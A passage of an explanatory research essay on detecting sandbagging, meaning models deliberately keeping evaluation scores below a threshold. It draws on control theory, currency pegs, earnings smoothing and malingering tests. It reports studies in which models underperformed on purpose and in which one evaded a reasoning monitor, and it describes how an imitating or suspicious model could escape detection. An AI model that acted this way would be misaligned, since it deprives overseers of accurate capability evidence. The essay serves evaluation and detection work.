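Evaluators can get much better evidence if they choose the threshold themselves. At the start of each run, the evaluator picks a level at random and tells the model that scores above it will bring restrictions. The questions stay the same. The score should follow the announced level if the model is deliberately keeping its score under the threshold, but not if it is answering honestly.

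In the proportional model, raising the target by one point raises the score by k/(1 + k) points, where k is the gain. This fraction is the compensation ratio. If the model with an honest score of 90% and a gain of 9 adopts the announced threshold as its target, it scores 45% when the threshold is 40% and 72% when the threshold is 70%. The score rises 27 points for a 30-point rise in the threshold, a ratio of 0.9. If the model aimed 10 points below each threshold to be safe, both scores would be 9 points lower and the ratio would still be 0.9.

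The compensation ratio for difficulty requires an estimate of how far an honest score would have moved. Changing the threshold would not move an honest score, so the evaluator doesn't need item difficulties or reference models here. With 200 questions at each threshold, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so a rise of 27 points would be well outside sampling error. An imitator passes the difficulty checks, but this method could catch it if the imitator chooses which weaker model to copy according to the threshold.

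Some models might respond to the existence of a threshold without tracking its level. When asked for particular percentages, Claude Opus 5 got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, and a model like that could score 5% under either announced threshold. The evaluator should therefore include runs with no announcement, and runs with a notice that low scores bring the restrictions, because any alarming notice could distract a model and lower its score a little. If only the notice about high scores lowers the score, distraction is a poor explanation.

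### Telling models that high scores bring restrictions

Researchers have mostly used one threshold, 50%, and changed the consequence. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did this in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke and colleagues, 2024). The models had to solve multiplication problems and came across documentation describing the consequences of their scores. In one version, models that scored above 50% would lose their arithmetic skills. In the other, they had a reason to do well. According to *Lessons from a Chimp*, the researchers had also given the models the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research.

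Chaudhary later used a similar plain warning, with 600 questions per condition, and then made the warning more persuasive. The table gives accuracy under the plain warning only.

| Experiment | Model | Reason to score high | Reason to score below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 34% |
| Apollo Research, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 20% |
| Apollo Research, 2024 | o1 | 82% | 62% |
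| Chaudhary, arithmetic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Chaudhary, arithmetic | GPT-4o-mini | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Chaudhary, arithmetic | Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2% | 93.8% |

None of these averages lies just under 50%. Claude 3 Opus is the oddest case, because it already scored below the threshold when it had a reason to do well. It didn't need to withhold correct answers to stay under 50%, yet its accuracy still fell by 15 points. The 2024 results show that some models underperform when a document gives them a reason to, but are poor evidence that models regulate their scores toward a target.

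*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, includes an example in which o3 read that scoring above 50% in chemistry would prevent its deployment. In its reasoning, o3 decided to answer four of the ten questions correctly and six incorrectly, which is much closer to holding a score at a target. The researchers then trained models to reason about rules against covert behaviour. Across a broad set of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Those rates combine sandbagging with lying, sabotage and other behaviour, so they don't show how much scores changed.

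More recent models have mostly not lowered their scores, according to system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 99.6% on one of Apollo's tests when it had an incentive to score below 50%. On two other question sets, it scored 100% with and without the incentive. It was the first OpenAI model that Apollo had found not to sandbag on any test in this group.

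However, GPT-5.5's reasoning showed at least moderate awareness of an alignment evaluation in 52% of the samples with the incentive and in none without it. In some samples, the model identified the test as one for sandbagging. The incentive therefore gave the model both a reason to fail and a strong clue that someone was checking whether it would.

GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy didn't drop either when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly, according to OpenAI. In another of Apollo's sandbagging tests, the model was completely wrong about the purpose of the evaluation in about 70% of samples. Its steady accuracy in the first test could mean that it had no tendency to sandbag, or that it had misread what the researchers wanted to measure.

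OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could sandbag when instructed to. On 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, with three samples per question, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by the same amount. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had sandbagged, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly. Comparing scores under random announcements has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on what appears in the model's reasoning.

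Anthropic has relied more on reviewing its models' behavior. *Sandbagging*, a summary of the company's checks on Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 1,000 evaluation transcripts from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusal or deliberate inaccuracy. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. These reviews can cover real capability tests, where an announced threshold might look contrived, but they could miss a deliberately wrong answer that looks like an honest mistake.

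*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes tests of abilities that a deceptive model would need. Five test whether a model can get around oversight, and 11 test whether it can reason about itself and its surroundings. A model that fails them is less likely to be able to keep its score at a target without being detected. The tests don't measure whether its score would move with a threshold.

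### Whether the prompts ask for the behaviour

*Lessons from a Chimp* criticises research in which researchers more or less instruct a model, through the prompt, to do what they then report. If they tell a model to underperform and it does, it may simply be following instructions. The same explanation applies, less directly, when they give it a goal and then mention that a high score would get in the way. The paper compares this with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. The lead researcher watched the recordings and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

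The paper also suggests that the result may seem alarming largely because of the menacing story. A model might waver between two desserts if someone asks it to recommend one and then says the other is better. That is a similar conflict between instructions, and nobody would find it alarming. An evaluator could test whether such a conflict explains the result by attaching a trivial consequence to the same threshold, such as telling the model that scores above 50% will go into a different spreadsheet. If accuracy falls just as far, the model is probably responding to a suggestion in the text.

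Apollo's researchers partly addressed this in 2024 by repeating the experiment without giving the models any goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus still underperformed. However, the documentation still pointed to a threshold and a reason to stay below it.

Chaudhary cites a different result as evidence against mere instruction-following. In 2,419 cases, a model had answered correctly under the ordinary notice but wrongly under the persuasive one. Chaudhary replaced the model's reasoning from the persuasive run with its reasoning from the ordinary run. In 99.3% of these cases, the persuasive-run reasoning had shown signs of sandbagging and the replacement restored the correct answer.

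The model's recovery after its reasoning was replaced is weak evidence that it was doing more than obeying the notice. The replacement reasoning had already led to the correct answer once, so it isn't surprising that it did so again. A model that was only obeying the notice would also have mentioned it in its reasoning and recovered when that reasoning was removed. The result does suggest that the written reasoning affected the answers, but that is a separate question.

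If a paragraph in a folder lowers a model's score by 65 points, nobody should trust the score when such a paragraph might be present, whatever the model's motive. But the motive matters a great deal for predicting what the model will do in an ordinary capability test without the paragraph, because a model that only follows suggestions would answer the test questions honestly.

### Changing beliefs by training

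Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoid putting such claims in a prompt because a model may not believe them, or may recognise them as a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. They instead use synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on invented documents written as though a claim were true. The model can then draw on the claim without seeing it in the prompt.

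Researchers trained one copy of each model on the claim that the automatic grader rewarded completing the task, and another on the claim that it rewarded honesty. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. For a late training checkpoint of o3, without safety training, the task-completion copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the honesty copy 9%, with about 300 samples each. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

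With the earlier checkpoint, both copies broke the promise much less often than the model had before this training, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. Without the second copy, an experimenter could have mistaken this side effect for a change in belief. The same design would work for a test score. One copy would learn that high scores bring restrictions and the other that low scores do, and both would take the test with no announcement.

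*Propensities Please* comes closer to that experiment. Its sandbagging test gave Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, ordinary data-analysis questions presented as a dangerous-capability evaluation, along with the note about a ceiling on correct answers. Before the extra training, the model deliberately answered 43% of the questions wrongly. In about half of the cases, it doubted the note in its reasoning and then nearly always answered honestly. After training on documents that described the evaluation as real, it almost never doubted the note and deliberately answered 96% of the questions wrongly. Without the note, the model never sandbagged, before or after training.

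The experiment used 110 questions before training and 116 after, all of which the model had answered correctly without the note. Across six variations of the story and the wording, sandbagging rose from 47% to 86%, so the effect wasn't tied to one phrase. But besides making the note believable, the documents described earlier versions of the model that had exceeded the ceiling, lost much of their ability and gone out of use within a month, so some of the increase may come from higher stakes.

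The criticism of leading prompts applies fully here. The system prompt gave the model a goal, told it that a high score would end its pursuit of that goal, and instructed it to perform at a safe level without revealing this. The researchers don't present the result as Kimi's natural behaviour. They had first tested 13 open-weight models without such instructions and found none that hid their aims from evaluators. The experiment shows that a model with a reason to sandbag may answer honestly because it doubts the announcement, and that training can remove the doubt.

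Training could also create the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. The researchers checked for this on a different task, in which a sales assistant could hide a drawback from a customer, using a version of GPT OSS 120B that other researchers had trained to seek reward. Training this model on documents stating that no one would check its honesty raised the rate of hiding the drawback from 9% to 33%. Documents on an unrelated subject raised it to 16%, an increase that could be chance. The original GPT OSS 120B stayed below 1% after the same training. These results are reassuring, but nobody ran the same controls on the sandbagging test.

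### Models that ignore or distrust the announcement

A model might hold its score at a target it acquired in training, perhaps from a developer's published safety framework. If that target were 55%, the model would score 55% whether the evaluator announced a threshold of 40%, 70% or none at all, and the random experiment couldn't distinguish it from an honest model with a true score of 55%. The experiment also wouldn't detect a model that always withholds 35 points.

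A model that suspects the announcement is bait could be more misleading, because it can answer everything correctly while the announcement is there and go back to withholding on tests that look consequential. Its score would be high and unaffected by the threshold, much like GPT-5.5's 99.6%. Such a score shows that the model withheld almost nothing on those questions, but not how it would behave on a test of dangerous skills with no announcement.

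Runs without an announcement can expose this model if it withholds on them, because it would then score higher with the warning than without. An honest model has little reason to improve when it learns that a high score will be punished. But if the model recognises the whole experiment, it can give the same answers in every condition. Repeating false announcements may make that easier, since descriptions of the experiments can end up in later models' training data. Synthetic documents may delay the problem, but *Propensities Please* warns that very advanced models might discount a planted belief that seems too convenient, or resist the training. A score that follows the threshold is therefore good evidence of regulation, while a score that doesn't change could come from an honest model, a fixed target or an announcement that the model didn't believe.

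## Making undisclosed changes to the test

An announced threshold reveals regulation only if the model believes the announcement. An evaluator can avoid this problem by changing the test without telling the model. If hints make the questions easier but the score hardly rises, the model may be withholding more answers to offset the hints.

A model may treat an easy form and a hard form as separate tests and choose a target for each. Small changes to one test are less likely to move the target. The evaluator can also randomly choose which copies of the test to change, so that only the change or chance can explain a difference in scores.

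### The test for the controlled variable

The idea comes from perceptual control theory, which William Powers and his colleagues based on control engineering. The theory treats behaviour as a way of keeping what an organism perceives close to a desired state. *You Say You Had a Revolution* (Marken, 2009) describes its main experimental method, the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter guesses which variable the system is holding steady, disturbs it, and predicts how far it would move if nothing resisted. If it moves about that far, the guess was wrong.

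Marken gives the example of a beaver that may be building a dam to silence the sound of running water. To test this guess, the experimenter plays the sound through a loudspeaker nearby. If the noise stays loud, the beaver isn't controlling it. If the beaver piles material around the loudspeaker until the noise stops, the guess could still be right. Nobody has run this test systematically on beavers.

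One disturbance isn't enough, because it may affect several variables. If a heater near a thermostat makes the furnace cut its output, the system may be controlling temperature, but a system that controls humidity could react the same way. The experimenter therefore keeps testing until every disturbance that should move the suspected variable has been shown to have little effect on it.

Powers demonstrated the effect of control with a tracking task. People moved a handle to keep a cursor on a fixed target while an invisible disturbance pushed the cursor away. The handle movements had a correlation of about −0.99 with the disturbance and almost none with the cursor, even though the cursor was their only guide to how to move. Marken repeated the task, using the same disturbance in two trials. The handle movements were nearly identical in both trials, but the cursor movements were not correlated.

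Kennaway's simulated controller produced almost the same correlations. In an evaluation, the measured score corresponds to the cursor, and the points the model withholds, which the evaluator can't see, correspond to the handle.

People are bad at spotting control by watching. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, showed viewers a video of two people pulling on a knotted rubber band with pens. One of them had been told to keep the knot over a dot. None of the roughly 100 viewers in the first study guessed this, and only 13% did in the second. Many thought the person was drawing something, such as two kangaroos boxing. In a third study, 5 of 40 viewers told to watch the knot guessed correctly, compared with 4 of 39 told to watch the pen. Someone reading a model's wrong answers one by one could also explain each one separately and not notice that the total stays steady.

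### Turning it into a procedure

The evaluator starts by guessing what the model holds steady. The obvious candidate is the percentage of correct answers, but it could be the number of correct answers or the score in one dangerous subject. To distinguish a fixed percentage from a fixed number, the evaluator can double the test from 50 questions to 100. A model that holds its percentage at 55% will get about 55 right on the longer test, while one that holds the number at 28 will still get 28. To check whether the model regulates only the dangerous subject, the evaluator can add easy questions on a harmless one. A model that regulates its total score will have to withhold more correct answers, while one that regulates only the dangerous subject won't change its behavior.

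The next step is to choose a change with a predictable effect on an honest score. Each candidate has its own drawback.

| Change | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Harder variants of the questions | May push the honest score below the target, where the model has nothing to withhold |
| Hints | Do nothing for a model that ignores them |
| Worked examples | May add little for a model that already knows the method |
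| Tools, such as a calculator | Easy to notice, and can change what the test measures |
| Longer thinking time | Also gives the model longer to plan its wrong answers |
| Paraphrases | Barely move the average score of many models |

The model must be able to tell that the change makes the questions easier or harder. Control systems control their input, not their output, according to an article on the website of IAPCT (2022), an association for perceptual control theory. For a model taking a test, that input is its own estimate of its score. If the evaluator quietly accepts answers that the grader used to reject, the measured score rises but the model's estimate does not, so the model has no reason to withhold more correct answers. Its compensation ratio would be 0, the same as an honest model's. The evaluator therefore needs a change whose effect the model will notice without recognizing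 its purpose, such as a formula printed under a question, as in a textbook.

The evaluator should also apply the change to every question on a form, with each form in its own conversation, rather than to a random half of the questions. Suppose a model could get 60% of ordinary questions right and 80% of those with hints, but holds its total score at 55%. On a form with half of each, it could score 70%, so it spoils about a fifth of its correct answers. If it picks them at random, it scores 47% on the ordinary questions and 63% on those with hints. That 16-point difference is nearly as large as the 20 points it would show if it spoiled no answers, so the compensation ratio is only about 0.2. If the evaluator instead compares forms without hints to forms with hints on every question, the model scores 55% on both, and the ratio is 1.

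### A worked example

The model from the earlier sections could score 90% but aims for 55% with a gain of 9, so it scores 58.5%. The evaluator prepares 40 forms of 50 questions and adds hints to 20 of the forms, chosen at random. The hints would raise this model's honest score from 90% to 95%, a step of 0.75 logits. The same step would raise an honest model's score from 58.5% to about 75%, a rise of 16 points.

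The evaluator runs several reference models that score near 58.5% and finds that they gain about 16 points. The suspect gains half a point, from 58.5% to 59%, so its compensation ratio C is 1 − 0.5/16, or 0.97. The approximate standard error is

SE(C) = √(s² + (1 − C)²t²)/D,

where D is the expected change, t is the standard error of D, and s is the standard error of the observed change. With 1,000 questions in each condition, s is 2.2 points. If t is 2 points, it hardly matters here, because C is so close to 1. The standard error of C is about 0.14, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 1.24.

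That interval is valid only if an honest suspect would gain as much as the average reference model, but honest models differ in how much they benefit from a hint. Counting only chance error, the suspect's result is 7 standard deviations below the average. If honest models' gains also vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the result is about 2.8 standard deviations below. If they vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, it is only 1.9 below, which an unusual but honest model could produce. Asking the suspect more questions wouldn't help at that stage. The evaluator would need a change that affects honest models more uniformly, or several different changes.

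For scores near 50%, the number of questions needed in each condition is roughly

n = 4/(C × D)²,

with D written as a fraction. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true compensation ratio of C at the usual 5% significance level, if D is known exactly.

| Change in an honest score | Questions per condition, full compensation | Questions per condition, half compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 points | 160 | 630 |
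| 5 points | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 2 points | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.4 points | 250,000 | 1,000,000 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of questions, so a change worth less than about 5 points is seldom practical.

Refusals and answers cut off by a length limit can also keep a score from rising with hints, so they need separate counts here too.

### How much honest scores move

Rewording a question often changes whether a model gets it right, but the gains and losses can largely cancel out across a benchmark. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the wording of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original questions to the most damaging change of each type for four of the models tested.

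| Model | Damage to words | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing the questions lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score so little that a steady score under paraphrase is no evidence of regulation. GPT-5's score fell over ten times as much, so an evaluator who used GPT-5 as the reference would wrongly expect Claude's score to fall. Another model wrote the paraphrases, and its wording may have made some questions clearer.

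Damage to words, such as typos, missing words and extra spaces, is more promising. It lowered the score of every model tested by between 6.5 and 9.4 points, although the models differed greatly in ability. An expected drop that varies so little is easier to defend, and typos look like ordinary carelessness. But these figures come from the worst change in the group. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU by only about 2 points. Both commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may be less affected.

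Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, report what looks like far greater sensitivity. They reworded 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 versions per problem, and gave them to eight open models. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wording of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It answered only 38.2% of the problems correctly in every version, and 99.2% correctly in at least one.

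With 20 versions, a model that fails a problem 4–5% of the time has a more than 50% chance of failing it at least once, so these extremes don't mean that some other wording of the test would give Phi-4 a score of 38%. Thakur and colleagues did find, though, that models with original scores above 60% always lost more problems than they gained, while results below 60% split evenly. A strong model that deliberately holds its score down to 55% might therefore react to rewording differently from an honest model with that score, but its deliberate errors would make the comparison less clear.

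Extra reasoning also changes scores less than one might expect. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, the reasoning corrected 2.4 times as many answers as it spoiled, but the average loss from damaged wording fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4. Extra reasoning can matter more on hard questions, so the evaluator should measure its effect on the test being used. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, reports results at each model's lowest and highest reasoning effort, and other benchmarks could supply similar reference values. In *JFinBench*, having a second model regrade 128 answers from each tested model moved overall scores by up to 1.7 points, so grading differences could hide an expected change of that size.

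A nonsignificant difference doesn't show that a score stayed the same, because the test may have been too small to detect a change. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) uses a better check, an equivalence test, to compare eight models' scores on law-school admission questions under three prompts: an ordinary one, a detailed one that cast the model as an expert instructor, and one that asked for only a letter. Two scores count as the same only if the data rule out a difference of more than 2 points in either direction. An evaluator looking for regulation could use the same method to show that a score did not move.

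Even a meaningless change of wording can alter some answers, so the evaluator should include one as a control. *Compared to What?* (2026) compares the effects of targeted changes to a prompt with those of neutral paraphrases. Of 14 effects that stood out from the ordinary variation between repeated answers, 12 were no longer significant when compared with the paraphrases. The two tests also used different statistics, which may explain some of the drop. When the change being tested is a hint, the control could be a useless remark of the same length in the same place. The difference between the hint's effect and the remark's effect then measures the effect of the help itself.

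### Why the changes must be random

Records of a working control system can mislead engineers who want to know how its parts behave. Suppose a machine's output is y = ga + d, where a is the controller's action, g is the effect of that action and d is an outside disturbance. The controller follows the rule a = −ky. In the records, y always equals −a/k, so a regression of output on action gives a slope of −1/k. This is the reciprocal of the coefficient in the controller's rule, and it doesn't depend on g.

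Adding a random signal w to the action solves this. The rule becomes a = w − ky, and the engineer uses only the parts of a and y that vary with w. Because w is unrelated to d, dividing the covariance of y and w by the covariance of a and w gives exactly g. Engineers call this closed-loop identification, and Forssell and Ljung described its main methods in the late 1990s.

Controlguru's *Do Not Model Disturbance Driven Data for Controller Tuning* gives a practical example with a water tank under proportional control. The operator changes the desired level from 2.2 metres to 2.4, then to 2.0 and back to 2.2, while other conditions stay the same. These steps make the controller act strongly enough for its effect on the level to be clear. In an evaluation, randomly announced thresholds would serve as the desired level, if the model treated them as real.

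Hints and harder questions act at a different point in the loop, by changing the honest score. In existing results, the honest score and the target may move together. Suppose a model with a gain of 9 lowers its target by half a point for every point that a harder test takes off its honest score. Its measured score then falls by 0.55 points for each point the honest score falls, so its compensation ratio appears to be 0.45. If the evaluator instead varies the hints at random on what the model treats as the same test, the target doesn't change and the ratio is 0.9.

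### Watermarks in industrial control

Factories and power plants face a similar problem when an intruder tampers with their sensors. The intruder can record the readings on a normal day and replay them while damaging the equipment, and the replayed readings look plausible because they are real measurements from that earlier day.

In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed a defence now called physical watermarking. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands. In a real plant, slightly more power to a pump produces slightly more flow a moment later, so traces of the signal reappear in the sensor readings. The old recording carries traces of an old signal, which don't match the new one. Watermarking makes control slightly worse, since the plant is always making small movements that it doesn't need.

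In the worked example, the secret signal is the random list of which forms carried hints. The correlation between that list and the 40 form scores should be nearly 0.8 for honest models scoring near 58.5%, and close to zero for the suspect. The evaluator can also use the list to check the result without assuming a bell curve. To do this, the evaluator subtracts the expected 16 points from every form with hints, then reassigns the hint labels at random thousands of times. If the suspect gained as much as expected, the remaining difference between forms with and without hints should be typical of the differences that reshuffling produces.

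The parallel with industrial control is incomplete because the intruder replays the recording without seeing the signal, while a model reads every hint. Only the list of changes and its purpose are secret, so the model can respond to each change as it arrives. The closest equivalent to a replayed recording would be a model that chose which questions to answer correctly before seeing them.

### Asking the same question twice

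Rewording questions does little to change a model's average score, but it can show whether the model fails consistently. *Same Question, Different Lies*, a 2026 paper by Lin and colleagues, is based on the assumption that a model lacking an ability fails in the same way when a question is rephrased. A model that fails deliberately has to choose how to fail each time, and its choices may be inconsistent.

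*Same Question, Different Lies* describes a method called cross-context consistency, which puts each question to the model in several wordings. Another program turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The evaluator averages the distances between the embeddings and treats a large average as a sign of sandbagging. The method needs no training examples and no access to the model's internals. The paper reports that it still separated honest from sandbagging models where other methods that used only outputs failed. The tests covered models prompted to sandbag and models trained to do so.

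Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, put its detection rate at 67%, with false alarms on 5% of honest cases. They also explain why a higher detection rate may be misleading. A lie detector trained on embeddings caught 89% of sandbagging when different models had supplied the honest and dishonest answers, but only 2% when both came from the same model, because it had learned to tell the models apart.

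A simpler version counts how often two wordings of a question give one right and one wrong answer. If a strong model spoils answers at random to average 50% on every question, its two answers disagree half the time. An honest model with a 90% chance on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest also averages 50%, but its answers disagree only 18% of the time. This method would miss a model that deliberately fails the same questions however they are worded. Thakur and colleagues also found that genuine failures often disappear when the wording changes, which casts doubt on the assumption that they persist. For 37.6% of the problems in one hard mathematics set, Mistral-7B failed the original wording but solved at least one other version.

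Reordering the answer options is another change that shouldn't much affect the score of a model that answers honestly. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, the Llama model told to underperform chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. If the evaluator secretly moved the correct answers to those two positions, such a model's score would rise even though the questions were no easier.

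A more ambitious change is to hide the fact that the model is being tested. *Playing Dumb*, a LessWrong post, describes biosecurity questions written both as exam questions and as casual requests. Three frontier models instructed to sandbag scored at least 50 percentage points lower on the exam versions. Without those instructions, according to the post, the difference was negligible. Unlike the compensation ratio, this comparison could also expose an imitator or a model that always withholds 35 points, provided that it withholds only when it recognises a test. But the evidence comes from models told to sandbag, and a casual question about dangerous biology may still look like a test to a newer model.

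### Noticed changes, slow reactions and imitators

A model that recognises the experiment can let its score rise with the hints. To look honest, it has to guess how much a weaker model would gain from them, and it may guess badly. Repeating one kind of hint gives it more practice at guessing, so the evaluator should use several kinds, mix them with harmless changes, and include some changes that are new to the model.

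The model may also react too slowly for the experiment to detect. Under the gentle tally described earlier, a model's chance of a correct answer falls by 5 percentage points for every answer it is ahead of its target pace. If hints begin partway through a long conversation and add 16 points to its chance on each question, it gains an average of 14.5 points over the first five questions, a compensation ratio of only 0.1. The ratio reaches 0.63 over 50 questions and 0.9 over 200. An evaluator who switched the hints on and off every few questions would wrongly conclude that the model was honest.

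Marken explains in *The Study of Living Control Systems* that a control system works properly only if it responds more slowly as its gain, or how strongly it corrects errors, increases. If language models face the same trade-off, those that hold their scores most tightly may need the longest runs of changed questions before their reaction shows. Some could adjust only between evaluations, so changing questions within a single session would not reveal them.

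If an imitator reacts to changes as a weaker model would, its compensation ratio is near 0. For example, if hints would raise the weaker model's score from 58.5% to 75%, the imitator's score rises to 75% too, exactly as the evaluator expects. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, imitators evaded output-based methods that included interventions as well as transcript reading. New changes at least make imitation harder, because there is no public record of how a weaker model would respond to a hint the evaluator has just written.

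## Examining how the points are lost

When a model keeps its score close to the target, the score reveals little about how the model regulates it. The points the model withholds are much more informative, because their number has to rise and fall with anything that would otherwise have moved the score. Similarly, in the tracking task described earlier, the cursor barely moved, while the handle mirrored the disturbance almost perfectly.

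An evaluator can't directly observe a model withholding points, but each withheld point corresponds to a wrong answer in the record, often with written reasoning. The evaluator may also have access to the model's internal computations. Economists faced a similar problem with currencies and company accounts, and looked for signs of regulation in the actions that keep a figure steady.

### Currency pegs

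A central bank that wants to keep its currency near a fixed rate buys the currency when its price falls and sells it when the price rises, which changes the bank's reserves of foreign money. It can also raise interest rates to make the currency more attractive. A steady exchange rate may therefore mean that little is disturbing the currency, or that the bank is working hard to hold it in place.

Calvo and Reinhart (2000), in *Fear of Floating*, checked whether countries that said they let their currencies float actually did, using monthly data on 39 countries from 1970 to 1999. The dollar-yen rate changed by less than 2.5% in 61% of months. For Bolivia, Canada and India, which also said they floated, the figure was 94–96%. These currencies might have faced fewer shocks, and the exchange rate alone doesn't show how far it would have moved without intervention.

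Calvo and Reinhart therefore looked at reserves and interest rates. Japan's reserves changed by less than 2.5% in 74% of months, compared with 28% for Mexico and 6% for South Korea after its financial crisis. Interest rates changed by half a percentage point or less in 82% of months in the United States, but in only 9% in Mexico. Mexico's reserves varied 25 times as much as Japan's, even though its exchange rate alone made it look more like a true floater than any other recent floater. Similarly, a model's score can vary a good deal from test to test while the model is still regulating it.

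The version of the paper published in 2002 combined these measures in a single index, which Holland (2006), in *Exchange Rate Volatility and the Fear of Floating in Brazil*, gives as

λ = variance of the exchange rate / (variance of interest rates + variance of reserves).

A low λ means the exchange rate is steady while the central bank's instruments vary a lot. Holland objects that a central bank may change interest rates for another reason, such as controlling inflation. Investors' fear of a default can also move the exchange rate and interest rates together. The reserve figures can mislead too, because a central bank can hide some of its intervention. Calvo and Reinhart mention that Ireland drew on credit lines during the European currency crisis of 1992–93, and that Thailand borrowed dollars in the futures market in 1997.

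*Is Reserve Volatility Inversely Related to Exchange Rate Flexibility?* (Bleaney and Tian, 2020) studied a large sample of countries from 1980 to 2019 and found that reserves varied no more under pegs than under floating rates. Bleaney and Tian think the most likely explanation is that traders seldom attack a peg they believe in, so the central bank has little to do. Similarly, a model that holds its score at a target may vary little in how much it withholds if all its tests are equally hard. The evaluator will learn more by comparing the model's wrong answers on easier and harder tests.

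### Smoothed earnings

A company's operating earnings consist of the cash it took in from its business plus adjustments called accruals, which cover things like sales that customers haven't paid for yet. Managers have some freedom in setting accruals. If a company takes in $10 million one year and $2 million the next, it could report $6 million in both years by recording accruals of −$4 million and then +$4 million.

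Leuz, Nanda and Wysocki (2003), in *Earnings management and investor protection*, looked for this kind of smoothing in the 1990s accounts of 8,616 companies in 31 countries. For each company, they divided the standard deviation of operating earnings by the standard deviation of operating cash flow, then took each country's median. They also calculated the correlation between changes in accruals and changes in cash flow. The table shows four of the countries.

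| Country | Earnings variation divided by cash-flow variation | Correlation of accruals with cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.765 | −0.740 |
| United Kingdom | 0.574 | −0.807 |
| Japan | 0.560 | −0.905 |
| Austria | 0.345 | −0.921 |

In the proportional model of a held score, the counterpart of the first measure is the standard deviation of the measured scores divided by that of the honest scores. This ratio equals one minus the compensation ratio, or 1/(1 + k), where k is the gain. If accruals only offset cash flow, Austria's figure would correspond to a compensation ratio of about 0.66 and the United States' to about 0.24.

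Accruals also have honest uses, such as recording a sale in the right year when a company delivers goods in December and receives payment in January. Leuz and colleagues therefore expect a negative correlation between accruals and cash flows even in honest accounts, and treat only an unusually strong one as a sign of smoothing. Similarly, an evaluator needs honest reference models to judge whether a pattern is unusually strong.

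Errors in the accruals can also distort the correlation. Many companies didn't publish their cash flow, so Leuz and colleagues calculated it by subtracting accruals from earnings. Any error that makes the accruals too high makes the cash flow too low by the same amount, which pushes the correlation towards −1. An evaluator could make a similar mistake by predicting the honest score on each test and subtracting the measured score to estimate the withheld points. Wherever the prediction is too high, the estimate of withholding is too high as well, so predictions and estimates will tend to rise together even if the model is honest. The evaluator needs evidence of withholding that doesn't come from the score itself.

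### Scoring below the answer-key floor

Clinicians who suspect that someone is feigning memory loss can give a test with two possible answers to each question. A person who remembers nothing should get about half right. On 100 questions, guessing would produce a score of 35 or lower only about twice in 1,000 tests, so a person who scores that low has probably recognised correct answers and avoided them. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, notes that scoring below chance takes more knowledge than scoring at chance. Below-chance scores are rare even among malingerers, so the test gives few false alarms but misses most malingerers.

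Gan and colleagues work out the equivalent limit for a multiple-choice test whose correct answers may not be spread evenly over the letters. Suppose that letter c is correct for a share p(c) of the questions, and that a model chooses letter c with probability q(c), whatever the correct answer is. Its expected score is

Σ p(c)q(c).

The probabilities q(c) add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the shares p(c) and can't be lower than the smallest share, which is the answer-key floor. In the 492 reasoning questions that Gan and colleagues used, the rarest correct letter was D, at 23.7%. A model that always answered D would score 23.7%, and any other strategy that ignored the correct answer would average at least that.

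A guessing model can fall below the floor by bad luck. On 250 questions, its score has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so it would score below about 19% only 5% of the time. When asked to get 40% of the questions right, Claude Opus 5 scored 22.4%, which is only half a standard error below the floor, so luck could explain it. When asked for 30%, Claude scored 5.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.2%, which are both too low to be explained by luck.

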